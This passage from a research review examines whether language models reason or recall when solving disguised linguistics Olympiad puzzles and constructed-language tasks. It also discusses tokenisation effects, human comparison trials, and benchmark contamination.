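The longer answers are the most informative because a model is unlikely to guess them. GPT-4o got 7% of these right in the original spelling and 1% in disguise. For some of its correct answers, it seems to have translated using what it already knew of the language. When asked for the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales", it wrote *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*, although the material needed to work this out had been removed from the prompt. It could also have memorised the answer, and this control alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

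The other experiment used five puzzles from the 2025 competition that were not yet online, so no model could have memorised their answers. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high | 10 | 8 | 2 |

All four models still did worse on the disguised versions, so memorised answers cannot fully explain the drop. Scores fell less for the two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, than for the other two. The size of these drops is very uncertain because there were only five puzzles. Some memorisation could also have raised scores on the other 82.

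### What the drop measures

Khouja and colleagues conclude that models "often rely on shortcuts rather than genuine reasoning". The drop in scores when the language is disguised is evidence that models use prior knowledge when they can, but a large drop doesn't mean that a model reasons badly. A Finnish speaker who is good at puzzles would get nearly everything right in a Finnish puzzle and somewhat less in the disguised version. A model that guessed at random would score the same on both. The disguised score is therefore a better measure than the drop of how well a model infers rules.

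The score on the disguised version may underestimate the model's reasoning ability if the strange spelling causes difficulties of its own. One possible cause is tokenisation, which divides text into tokens based on the letter sequences that were common in the text used to design it. A word that is normally a single token may break into several odd fragments when disguised. The model might then have trouble reading the puzzle even if it reasons well.

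Khouja and colleagues tested this explanation on Aya 23 35B, Cohere's model for 23 languages. They either put a dash between the letters of the puzzle language or made each letter a separate token. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| How the model read the words | Original | Disguised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 8.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
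| One token per letter | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Neither change improved the score on the disguised puzzles, and the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Both changes made the drop smaller, mainly by making the original puzzles much harder. The model may need familiar tokens to use its knowledge of a language, or it may just be bad at reading separated letters, which are rare in ordinary text. Aya also got more than 90% of the answers wrong in every condition, so the result is a poor guide to how stronger models would behave. GPT-5's accuracy on Petty and colleagues' artificial languages varied with the script while the grammar stayed the same, which suggests that unfamiliar strings can be a problem for strong models too.

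### The trial with 172 people

If the disguise makes a puzzle harder to read, it should also affect people who never knew the language. Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people online with degrees who spoke only English. Each person worked on one of six easy puzzles for 30 to 45 minutes, with either the original or a disguised spelling chosen at random. The researchers chose languages that Google Translate could not help with. They also replaced some of the vocabulary so that participants could not easily find the published solutions.

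The table compares their average scores, in percent, with the average for the models. Each figure for people on a single puzzle comes from 13 to 15 participants.

| Puzzle | People, original | People, disguised | Models, original | Models, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 39.9 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| Umbrian | 18.7 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 18.7 |
| Kabyle | 27.7 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 19.6 |
| Tariana | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 4.1 |
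| Ligurian | 22.9 | 24.8 | 44.8 | 16.9 |
| Amele | 15.0 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| All | 21.7 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 15.0 |

People did 5.7 percentage points worse on the disguised puzzles, and the models did 12.8 points worse. The difference was largest for Ligurian, a close relative of Italian, where the models lost 28 points and people gained two. We would expect this if the models had been using their knowledge of Italian and its relatives. But random answers would score 28.6 on that puzzle, and only the models' score on the original version was above chance.

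The participants knew almost nothing of these languages, though English may have helped a little with Umbrian and Ligurian because of shared Latin roots. Losing familiar cues therefore cannot explain most of the drop in their scores. They spent slightly less time on the disguised puzzles, and Khouja and colleagues speculate that the odd spelling made the task look harder and discouraged them. That explanation does not obviously apply to models.

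If the disguise lowers models' scores as much as it lowers people's, about half of the leading models' 11-point drop would have nothing to do with knowledge of the language. However, the estimate for people is too imprecise to rely on. After an adjustment for how many people attempted each puzzle, their scores fell by 5.8 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from no drop to a drop of about 12 points, which is as large as the leading models' drop. Most participants also found the puzzles extremely hard, and half of them scored no better than chance.

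In the paper's main text, models' scores on the same six puzzles fall from 45% to 37%, a smaller loss than in the appendix. The two figures probably cover different sets of models. According to the main text, reasoning models lost only about as much as people did, so the trial gives little evidence that prior knowledge explains their drop. That result does not extend to Finnish or Japanese, because the trial deliberately left out languages that online translation tools handle well.

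Khouja and colleagues accept that exposure to a language may not explain the whole drop in scores. The trial also doesn't show that people are much better at such puzzles, since the participants were beginners and scored about as low as the average model on the disguised versions.

### Giving models the steps

If models fail on disguised puzzles because they cannot find the right reasoning steps, telling them the steps should help. Members of the team wrote out the steps for two puzzles with short solutions and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini. All four improved, and their average score on the disguised versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76.

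The models could evidently read the disguised words well enough to apply the guidance, so at least some of their errors came from failing to find the steps on their own. Even when given the steps, they got about a quarter of the answers wrong, perhaps because they applied the rules badly or had trouble with unfamiliar strings. The researchers report the effect of the guidance only on disguised versions, so the same help might have raised scores on the originals just as much and left the gap unchanged. The two puzzles were also much easier for these models than the average puzzle.

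This resembles the Zhuang result, where models could often apply a grammar rule but had trouble working out which one they needed. In an Olympiad puzzle the model also has to discover the rule, which is much harder for some kinds of grammar than for others.

### More attempts at the same puzzle

A score based on one attempt may also understate what a model can infer. Garnham and Shareghi tested this in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?* (2026), using all 82 puzzles with one disguise for each. They generated 32 answers to every question and took the average score as a baseline. They then tried several ways of choosing among the answers, such as taking the most common one.

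Their most elaborate method, LingOly-Team, is based on how people solve these puzzles. Up to 32 copies of the model work in parallel, and the method combines their answers into one. For most types of puzzle, each copy writes down as many rules of the language as it can find before answering the questions. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | Average of single attempts | LingOly-Team |
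|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.4 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.8 | 17.7 |

The prompts contained no extra information about the languages, so the models must have been able to infer more than their single attempts showed. Gemini gained the most. DeepSeek R1 gained less, possibly because it already reasoned at length before answering. Asking a model to pick the best answer did not work well. Garnham and Shareghi explain that checking an answer to one of these puzzles largely means solving the puzzle again, whereas in mathematics checking is often a separate and easier task.

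All three models still got most answers wrong. Garnham and Shareghi note that gold medallists at the international contest usually score between 65% and 90%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27% on the hardest level of LingOly-TOO. The contest's judges give partial credit and the benchmark does not, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### How much room is left

Khouja and colleagues say that models still have a lot of room to improve on LingOly-TOO. They base this on results from models from 2025 and earlier, of which GPT-5 did best. The three models that Garnham and Shareghi tested are no newer, so the claim may not hold for the best models at the end of 2026.

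Results on the unpublished international problems of 2026 suggest that those models would do considerably better. Claude Opus 4.8, which earned a gold-medal score from the jury, scored 68.1% on exact match, according to Sánchez and colleagues. Of the other leading models, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 45.0% and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 43.1%. GPT-5 had scored 31% on the hardest level of LingOly-TOO, whose problems come from an earlier stage of the competition. The scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because the international problems kept their real spelling and there were only five of them.

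Sánchez and colleagues tried a milder disguise on these problems. They removed each language's name and background information, such as its family and where people speak it, but kept the spelling. They ran seven models three times each and compared the geometric means of chrF and exact match. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and GPT 5.6 Sol from 55.8 to 50.2. Three of the other models also lost points and two gained, but none of the seven changes was statistically significant. These scores are not directly comparable with the main results, because they average three runs and leave out a step that cleaned up badly formatted answers.

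The only language with a significant loss was Yélî Dnye, from Papua New Guinea, where the average score fell by 5.8 points. The language's name is a clue to the puzzle, because *dnye* means "language" and one question asks for a translation of *nkéli dnye*, "English language". Models that used this clue were reasoning from the puzzle sheet, as a human contestant could, so the loss is not evidence of prior knowledge.

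The researchers also tested nine large models' existing knowledge of the five languages with four-option multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised real words 52.5% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT 5.6 Sol and 25% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the puzzles best, even though its overall knowledge score ranked only seventh. Knowledge and puzzle scores had a modest positive correlation of 0.38, which could easily be due to chance with only nine models.

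Prior knowledge therefore does not seem to explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did so well on these five languages. But all five have very little text online, so the result does not show how far the model's score would fall if a puzzle about Finnish or Japanese were disguised.

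## Whether models can handle grammar unlike that of languages they know

A language can be new to a model and still have grammar much like that of a language it knows. A model with a word list can translate much of a disguised version of French by replacing each word, but Kelpan's word order requires a rule that English does not have.

Grammar can be unfamiliar in several ways. Putting the verb last is unlike English but very common, as in Turkish and Japanese. Putting the object first is rare among the world's languages. A word with seven parts, like the Camlang word for "when you are answering", may have no rare features and still give the solver a lot to keep track of.

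If models rely on the languages they were trained on, they should struggle with even a simple rule when it is unlike English. If they learn the new grammar, they should struggle mostly with long words and many interacting rules, which should also be hard for people.

### Which features make Olympiad puzzles hard

*UNVEILING* covers 629 problems from 64 puzzles based on translated examples, in 41 languages. These are the puzzles left from modeLing's 48 and LingOly's 45 after the researchers removed those that GPT-4o could answer without the examples (7 from modeLing and 22 from LingOly).

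Two former Olympiad contestants with training in linguistics each solved every puzzle independently. They noted which of 50 features a solver had to work out, such as the order of noun and adjective or an ending that marks person. Most of the features came from the World Atlas of Language Structures. For each feature, they also recorded whether English has it or something like it, and whether the puzzle contained barely enough examples to reveal it. They agreed closely on which features were present (0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less closely on which had barely enough examples (0.63).

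The table shows how these labels correlate with exact-match scores across the puzzles, for six of the ten models.

| Model | Average score (%) | Number of morphological features | Similarity to English | Features with barely enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 22 | −0.50 | 0.39 | −0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 | −0.48 | 0.40 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38 | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 41 | −0.57 | 0.28 | −0.59 |
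| GPT-4 | 41 | −0.55 | 0.38 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | −0.64 | 0.26 | −0.57 |

(The paper's list of model versions gives GPT-4 Turbo for the model it calls GPT-4o.)

For GPT-4o, the number of morphological features accounts for about 41% of the variation between puzzles (the square of the correlation), and similarity to English for about 7%. DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, solved 61 to 65% of the problems, depending on the prompt, but its performance correlated even more strongly with the number of morphological features, at −0.74.

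Individual puzzles show the same pattern. Every model fully solved a morphology-free puzzle in Engenni, a Niger-Congo language, but none solved more than one question in Ayutla Mixe, a Mexican language whose verbs change form in several ways.

The best evidence that models depend on English comes from two puzzles with the same set-up. In the puzzle on Mapudungun, a language of Chile and Argentina, the adjective comes before the noun, as in English, and most models solved it completely. In the puzzle on Mixtepec Zapotec, a language of Mexico, the adjective comes after the noun, and no model got more than 30% of the questions right. That rule is very simple, so complexity does not explain the failure. But this is only one pair of puzzles, and they also differ in vocabulary.

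The overall correlations are harder to interpret. English has little morphology, so a puzzle with a lot of it is both complex and unlike English. The two collections also differ greatly in difficulty, with GPT-4o averaging 66% on the modeLing puzzles and 19% on those from LingOly, which involve more features per question and give fewer examples of each. Some of the correlation with morphology may reflect this difference. Exact-match scoring also strengthens the correlation, because every extra morpheme is another chance to get the whole answer wrong.

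All this suggests that the features are simply difficult. To confirm it, the researchers would have had to check whether the same features lower people's scores, but they did not.

### Do models fail to see the parts of words?

Models might do badly with morphology because they cannot easily identify where one morpheme ends and the next begins. In one Bangime puzzle, "hit" is *dara* when the subject is "the person" and *nɛdara* when it is "we". The model's tokens may not separate *nɛ* from *dara*.

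The researchers took nine puzzles that models had done badly on and marked the morpheme boundaries with spaces or @ signs. With spaces, Llama 3 70B's average score rose from 27% to 50%. Its score on Kutenai, a language of North America, rose from 40% to 100%, while its score on Ayutla Mixe stayed at zero. Every model that had scored above 15% on these puzzles improved, but three of the weakest barely changed.

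*UNVEILING* takes this as a sign that models need better tokenisers. If so, poor scores on these puzzles partly reflect tokenisation rather than difficulty with unfamiliar grammar. But the marks also reveal part of the solution. Solvers are meant to discover for themselves that *nɛ* is a separate unit, and the annotators used published grammars and the answers to place the marks, so a person would probably find the marked version easier too.

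Some of the evidence favours this second explanation. Even with the marks, GPT-4's tokens only partly matched the true morphemes, with an overlap of 0.62, where 1 means identical. Khouja and colleagues put dashes between letters, which breaks up tokens without revealing morphemes. The dashes did not help on disguised puzzles, though the model they tested was weaker than GPT-4. Putting the marks in the wrong places would be a better control, since it would change the tokens without revealing the morphemes.

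### Recasting English under other grammars

Olympiad puzzles mix new words with new grammar. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2026) removes the new vocabulary by keeping the words in English. A model receives an English sentence and a set of grammatical choices, such as the word order, the cases and how verbs mark tense. It then rewrites the sentence one feature at a time to produce a gloss.

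There are 45 sentences and nine sets of choices. Eight sets are loosely based on real languages, and the ninth, called "hard", combines rare features. It puts the object before the subject and the verb last, and it marks case with prefixes. In this language, "The children played in the park" should become:

*DEF-ABS-PLUR-child DEF-LOC-SING-park RECPAST-3PLABS-IND-play*

The labels before "child" mean that it is definite, in the absolutive case and plural. The label LOC replaces the English word "in", and the labels before "play" include a recent past tense and agreement with a plural subject. After seeing four worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost everything right, but it kept the word "in" and added an unnecessary label for the active voice. GPT-4o-mini wrote "park the in played children the", with no grammatical labels.

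Taguchi and Sproat conclude that models handle common patterns more easily than rare ones. Without the worked examples, the average error score across six models was 85.2 for the "hard" set and 28.3 for the Welsh-like set. But the "hard" set also requires far more grammatical marking, including six cases, four tenses and adjective agreement, while the Welsh-like set has no case marking or adjective agreement. This comparison cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity.

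They also report a weak correlation of 0.29 between rare word orders and errors in the position of words. They measured these errors as

$$\text{word-order error} = 100 \times \frac{\text{edits needed to correct the order}}{\text{number of words in the reference}}$$

These scores seem faulty. For the Arabic-like set, every published value is 0 or a whole-number multiple of about 15.46, the amount a single edit adds in a sentence of about six and a half words. The other eight sets show the same pattern. A score that covers 45 sentences should vary much more finely, so the program may have counted the edits in only one sentence per language. The correlation and half of the combined error score depend on these scores.

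A separate measure, of errors in the grammatical labels, does not have this problem. It matches each word with the closest word in the model's answer and ignores word order. The table shows scores on this measure when the models had the worked examples. Lower scores are better.

| Set of choices | Basic word order | Average of six models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-like | subject, verb, object | 26.1 | 8.6 |
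| Welsh-like | verb, subject, object | 27.2 | 4.1 |
| Vietnamese-like | subject, verb, object | 28.7 | 12.7 |
| Arabic-like | verb, subject, object | 33.0 | 13.8 |
| Mizo-like | object, subject, verb | 35.0 | 9.3 |
| Fijian-like | verb, object, subject | 36.9 | 24.8 |
| Turkish-like | subject, object, verb | 38.9 | 18.4 |
| Hixkaryana-like | object, verb, subject | 41.9 | 29.9 |
| "Hard" | object, subject, verb | 49.3 | 28.7 |

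The amount of grammatical marking matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer errors with the Mizo-like set, which has a rare word order but little marking, than with the Turkish-like set, which has a common word order and seven cases.

The French-like and Hixkaryana-like sets allow a fairer test of rarity because, apart from word order, their rules differ only in whether "we" has separate forms for including and excluding the listener. With the examples, all six models made more errors with the rare order, and GPT-5's error score rose from 10.4 to 33.8. This measure ignores word order, so misplaced words did not directly cause the increase. Without the examples, however, three models did worse with the rare order and three did better. Taguchi and Sproat ran each test only once, so the results only suggest that an unusual word order leads to other errors in the sentence.

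Models also had trouble removing English inflection. In languages that do not inflect their words, "played" should become "play", but models often left it unchanged. This looks like dependence on English, although the procedure makes it more likely by starting from an English sentence. Taguchi and Sproat acknowledge that this is likely to leave traces of English.

The worked examples and a summary of the grammar helped the better models a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on the grammatical labels fell from 47.6 to 16.7, whereas GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Taguchi and Sproat argue that a model can handle a rare word order without having seen real sentences in it, as long as it understands what a subject, an object and a verb are and what it means to put them in a given order. GPT-5's success with very rare word orders in small artificial languages supports this.

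### Are common patterns easier in themselves?

A rare grammatical pattern may be harder for a model because it appears less often in the training data. But patterns may also be common because learners find them easier, in which case a model could struggle with rare patterns even if it weren't imitating familiar languages.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, review experiments in which people learned small artificial languages. The learners saw nouns with only one modifier at a time. When they later had to combine modifiers, they tended to put adjectives closer to the noun than numbers or words like "this", even when their native language favoured the opposite arrangement.

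To see whether models would do the same, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trained small ones on Wikipedia text after splitting up every phrase with more than one such modifier. The models still preferred the usual order, as in "two fluffy dogs" over "fluffy two dogs", in 70 to 76% of test pairs. A preference for a common pattern can therefore arise without direct examples of it. But the rest of the text was ordinary English, which may have contained indirect clues.

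*Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) avoids that problem by training models only on artificial languages. The models tended to generalise to longer sentences more easily when the word order was plausible for a human language. Since these models had not learned English, some rare orders are probably harder to learn even without its influence. The experiment does not measure how much harder such an order is for a large model that has already learned many languages and is given the rule in its prompt.

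### Borrowed and made-up vocabularies

Jeong and colleagues found that models translated existing constructed languages into English better when the vocabulary was borrowed rather than made up, and the same was true when they translated from English. In translation from English, the models with downloadable weights averaged 21.3 on chrF++ for languages with borrowed words and 9.2 for those with made-up words.

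A language's borrowed vocabulary can raise a model's score even if the model translates nothing, because an English sentence copied unchanged shares many letter sequences with its translation into, say, Interlingua. The researchers therefore subtracted the score for copying the source, and the table shows the difference.

| Models | Direction | Made-up words | Borrowed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with downloadable weights | From English | −1.8 | 5.9 |
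| | Into English | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | From English | 15.6 | 22.6 |
| | Into English | 31.1 | 33.8 |

The difference almost disappeared when the two proprietary models translated into English. These models may have already known more of the made-up vocabularies, since the languages have public dictionaries and the prompt contained no teaching material.

Models seem to do better when they can recognise a language's words, wherever they come from. Volapük takes its vocabulary from natural languages but changes it heavily, as in its name, which combines altered versions of "world" and "speak". Models scored much lower on it than on most of the similar languages with borrowed words.

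Toki Pona shows that difficulty can also come from meaning. It has only about 130 words, so speakers combine them to express everything else. A hovercraft can be called a "water-moving house" and an eel a "rope fish". GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.1 when translating into Toki Pona but only 34.5 when translating out of it, the reverse of the usual pattern. A phrase made from such general words can have many meanings, and the model has to infer which one the writer intended.

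Jeong and colleagues then studied learning through fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on each of eight languages that had enough translated sentences. Scores for the two with made-up vocabularies, Quenya and Klingon, barely improved at first, then began to climb steeply after about 16,000 tokens of training text. After about a million tokens, their average for translation from English had risen from 8.3 to 62.4, while the average for the other six had risen from 33.0 to 57.2. Familiar words helped the model at first, but this advantage disappeared with enough training.

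These results are much better evidence about vocabulary than about grammar, because the researchers did not vary the two separately. Klingon has an unusual grammar, in which the object normally comes first and the subject last, and its chrF++ score still rose from 7.9 to 56.5. But chrF++ scores can be high even when correct words are in the wrong order, so the model may not have fully learned that rule.

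### Applying a rule and stating it

A model that has worked out an unfamiliar rule might be able to state it. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) compared three ways of completing a task: following a stated rule, working from examples alone, and inferring a rule from examples and writing it down before applying it. The paper tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama 2 models, so its results describe older models.

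One task used a tiny language of colours. *Lug* means "blue" and *dax* means "green". A colour followed by *bluf* appears twice, and one followed by *walm* appears three times. "Blue blue blue green green" is therefore *lug walm dax bluf*. The models saw five examples that together covered all six words of the language.

GPT-4 Turbo could usually state the meanings of the colour words but rarely those of the repeating words. With one method of choosing among its proposed rules, it was right about the colour word *lug* 88% of the time and about the repeating word *bluf* 15% of the time. From the example *lug bluf*, "blue blue", a model could conclude that *bluf* is another word for "blue", and it has to compare several sentences to rule that out.

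Whether a model stated a word's meaning correctly had little relation to how well it translated sentences containing that word. For the two GPT models, the correlations ranged from −0.29 to 0.24, and few were statistically significant. Similarly, in a separate task on arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success at naming the function was almost unrelated to its success at predicting the next output.

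Giving the models the correct rule usually helped on these simple tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the arithmetic functions rose from 30% to 96%. On the colour language, however, it did better with its own rules, some of which were wrong, than with the correct ones.

For Kalamang, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo about 18 grammatical features, such as whether the object comes before the verb. Each model could use up to ten batches of five translated sentences per feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 5 features right and GPT-4 Turbo got 4. Many of the wrong answers only expressed uncertainty, but three of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes match English. Its answers placed the verb before the object, and the adjective and the number before the noun, while Kalamang does the opposite in each case. Using rules the models had inferred themselves did not improve most of the Kalamang translations.

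A model may be using a rule even if it can't state it. Most English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" but can't explain why "fluffy two dogs" is wrong. A model may also state a rule correctly without having used it to get its answer. Using a rule and stating it therefore need separate tests, and the International Linguistics Olympiad gives marks for both.

On the 2026 problems, Sánchez and colleagues found that models sometimes contradicted themselves in their explanations or gave an example where the jury wanted a rule. But Claude Opus 4.8's gold-medal score suggests that the best models can state many of the rules they infer. The models of 2024 could rarely do this for a real language.

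### Resemblance or plain difficulty

The clearest signs that models depend on resemblance to languages they know come from failures on simple rules, which are hard to explain by complexity. Models failed on the Zapotec adjectives, and GPT-4 Turbo used English word order in Kalamang. *LingGym* (2025) found a similar tendency in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which often chose answers that made sense in English but broke the rules of the target language. These results agree, but they come from small comparisons or older models.

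More of the evidence fits general difficulty than unfamiliarity with the grammar. Scores fell when puzzles had more morphology or fewer examples of each feature, and when a language marked more grammatical distinctions, all of which any learner might find hard. Models did better with borrowed vocabulary, and in *LingOly-TOO* their scores tended to fall further when the disguised language was widely spoken. Both findings show that models depend on resemblance to languages they know, but mainly in the words.

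To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how people do on the same material, but neither *UNVEILING* nor Taguchi and Sproat compared people and models feature by feature. The few human results are hard to generalise from. On an Olympiad puzzle about Afrihili, an invented language, *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* reports scores of 89% for people, 48% for OpenAI's o1 and 31% for Claude. But the people had entered the hardest round of the competition, and both models are old. The student who learned Camlang handled an unusual mixture of features far better than GPT-5 did.

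Sánchez and colleagues report that at the 2026 international contest, the problem on Komnzo verb forms was easier for models, while the one on Iquito sentence structure was easier for people. With only one problem of each kind, this may reflect the particular puzzles more than any difference between morphology and syntax. Still, the result suggests that complex words were the main obstacle for the models in *UNVEILING* but are not always the main obstacle for newer models.

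A more direct test would give people and models two versions of an invented language that differ in a single rule, such as Kelpan with its own word order and Kelpan with English word order. If both groups' scores fell by about the same amount on the unfamiliar version, the drop would mean that the rule is harder to learn. People who speak only English might also rely on resemblance to English, so the test should include speakers of languages with other word orders.

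## Whether an unseen language stays unseen

A language makes a good test only if the model has not seen it in training. Benchmark makers are often confident that it has not. *Linguini* (2024), a set of problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, assumes that a model mostly knows nothing about the languages beyond what is in the prompt. *UNVEILING* calls such puzzles a "minimal contamination setting", although GPT-4o could answer nearly half of its LingOly puzzles without the examples. Liu and colleagues describe Camlang as "leakage-free".

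A test can leak in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not stop the others. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the safeguard that fails to stop them. Keeping the questions private prevents a model from training on them, but the model may still have trained on the published sources behind them, or on so many questions of the same type that it can skip the intended reasoning. If it has web access, it may also find answers during the test.

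### Public grammar books

Many published grammars are free online, including the Kalamang one. The Kalamang benchmark restricts access to its data, but Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that restricted benchmarks can still end up in training data indirectly, for example through other datasets or the output of models exposed to them.

*LingGym* shows how much of this material is publicly available. It uses 18 grammars from one open-access publisher, including the Kalamang book, and their source files are on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers extracted 19,612 example sentences, each linked to the passage of the grammar that it illustrates. They removed one word from each sentence and asked models to choose it from four options. One wrong option overlapped in form with the right answer, as "walking" does with "walked". Another was close to it in meaning, and the third was a random word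 from the same chapter.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten models as the prompt gained more information.

| Model | Sentence only | Plus glosses | Plus grammar passage | Plus translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.6 | 30.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38.7 | 46.8 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.6 | 48.2 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| o4-mini | 41.7 | 46.0 | 57.3 | 73.9 |
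| Gemma 3 12B | 43.6 | 47.0 | 59.5 | 74.0 |

Given only the sentence, all ten models scored above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that the models saw some of each language in training, but conclude that the effect is limited because the scores are far from perfect.

Exposure is a likely explanation, but a model could also beat 25% without it. Two of the wrong options were chosen because they resemble the right one, so a guesser who picks the option most like the others has an advantage. Many of the sentences also resemble a major language. A third are in Pichi, a creole with mostly English vocabulary, or Papuan Malay, a relative of Indonesian. An English speaker can partly understand the Pichi sentence *Di gɛ́l pikin ova-dráy ó*, "This girl is really too lean." Running the same questions in disguised spelling would help separate knowledge of the languages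 from good guessing.

Having a grammar in the training data also doesn't mean that a model can use the language. With no reference material in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash's translations to and from Kalamang scored lower than word-for-word substitution, so in 2024 the public grammar had apparently given it little usable knowledge. This can't be assumed of later models, which need their own no-context control.

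The same problem affects new Olympiad puzzles. One of the secret 2026 international problems was about Komnzo, a language whose full grammar came out in 2018 and is one of the 18 grammars in *LingGym*. A model could therefore have read a description of the rules that contestants had to discover.

### Well-known languages in published puzzles

Older Olympiad puzzles have a more obvious weakness, because they and their solutions are online. In *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, Majmudar and Filatova (2025) gave the LingOly puzzles to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It solved 19 of the 90 perfectly, only four of them from the two hardest levels. Most of the 19 were about well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. The researchers therefore ask whether o1 was solving the puzzles or just translating from languages it knew.

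They also cite a puzzle in which contestants match place names written in the Georgian alphabet with their English equivalents. A contestant has to work out the letters by comparing names, but a model that already knows the alphabet can read the names directly.

The perfect scores fit this explanation, but memorised solutions or easy puzzles could also explain them. The failures are even harder to interpret. Majmudar and Filatova name Wik-Mungkan, with 1,650 speakers, and Ngkolmpu, with about a hundred, as examples of languages with few resources on which o1 did badly. But both puzzles required solvers to match scrambled translations, and o1 returned its answers in alphabetical or numerical order, which the researchers scored as zero. The format may have caused these failures rather than the language. The large drops in score on disguised Finnish and Japanese puzzles are better evidence that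 models use what they know of a language, because the puzzles themselves stayed the same.

The same two researchers later tried to detect outside knowledge by deleting an example from a puzzle. In *Load-Bearing Context*, they looked for words that a question depends on and that appear in only one example. In one puzzle, the Pali word *hoti* ("is") appears in a single example, and two questions need it. Deleting that example should make both questions unanswerable from the prompt. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one such example.

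The researchers told three models to answer "N/A" when the prompt did not contain enough information. The models rarely did so, and their average scores fell only a little when the researchers removed the example whose loss was most damaging: from 73.0% to 66.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 31.3% to 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A small drop is expected because most questions in each puzzle were unaffected.

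On 21 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on a damaged version as on the original, even though it had judged the damaged version unsolvable when shown the answers. Its score rose on seven of them, including the Cherokee puzzle, where it went from 70% to 90%. *Load-Bearing Context* lists recall from training as one possible explanation but does not claim to have shown it.

Recall does not explain the seven score increases well, since removing an example should not improve a model's memory. Ordinary variation is a simpler explanation, because each model attempted each version only once. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the model may have got the affected questions wrong both times. Repeated attempts at only the affected questions would be a better test. Even then, a correct answer might come from a related word left in the puzzle, because the method treats *walk* and *walked*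 as unrelated.

### New text, familiar type

Writing new puzzles rules out memorised answers, but a new puzzle can still be very similar to an old one. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on near-copies of test items "soft contamination". They count an item as a near-copy if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

The researchers' search of Olmo 3's training data probably missed some near-copies. It covered only 1% of the data from the earlier stages of training. The model used to judge matches also made errors when tested on 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled themselves. It accepted at most 5.5% of the unrelated pairs by mistake, but missed up to 30% of the pairs in one category of near-copy.

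They then tested whether a realistic amount of soft contamination matters. For the programming benchmark MBPP, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were near-copies of any given test item. They applied that rate to MuSR, the reasoning benchmark, by training three models on 10,000 examples that included four near-copies of each of 125 questions. The table compares these models' accuracy on the other 125 questions with that of models trained on clean data.

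| Model | Advantage over clean training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 11.4 |

Olmo's advantage arose partly because the clean model got worse late in training. The rate is also uncertain for other tests, since MBPP consists of simple, common programming tasks and the researchers found no natural near-copies of MuSR questions. In a separate experiment, training on passages similar to MuSR questions, but not near-copies of them, barely changed accuracy. Training a model on a lot of text about linguistics may therefore do little by itself to improve its performance on language puzzles.

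Spiesberger and colleagues did not test language puzzles, which fit their definition less neatly. Suppose two Rosetta Stone puzzles use different languages that both put the adjective after the noun. A model that has learned to solve the first can look for the same word order in the second, but it still has to work out the second language's words and endings, so learning to solve one puzzle is not enough to solve the other.

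Disguised versions of the same puzzle are clearer examples of near-copies. A model that has learned the published solution could apply the same steps to any version. Khouja and colleagues found that giving models the steps raised their scores on two disguised puzzles, so remembering the steps would presumably help too. *LogitTrace* (2025) cites evidence from other benchmarks that rephrasing or translating a test item does not always remove the effects of contamination.

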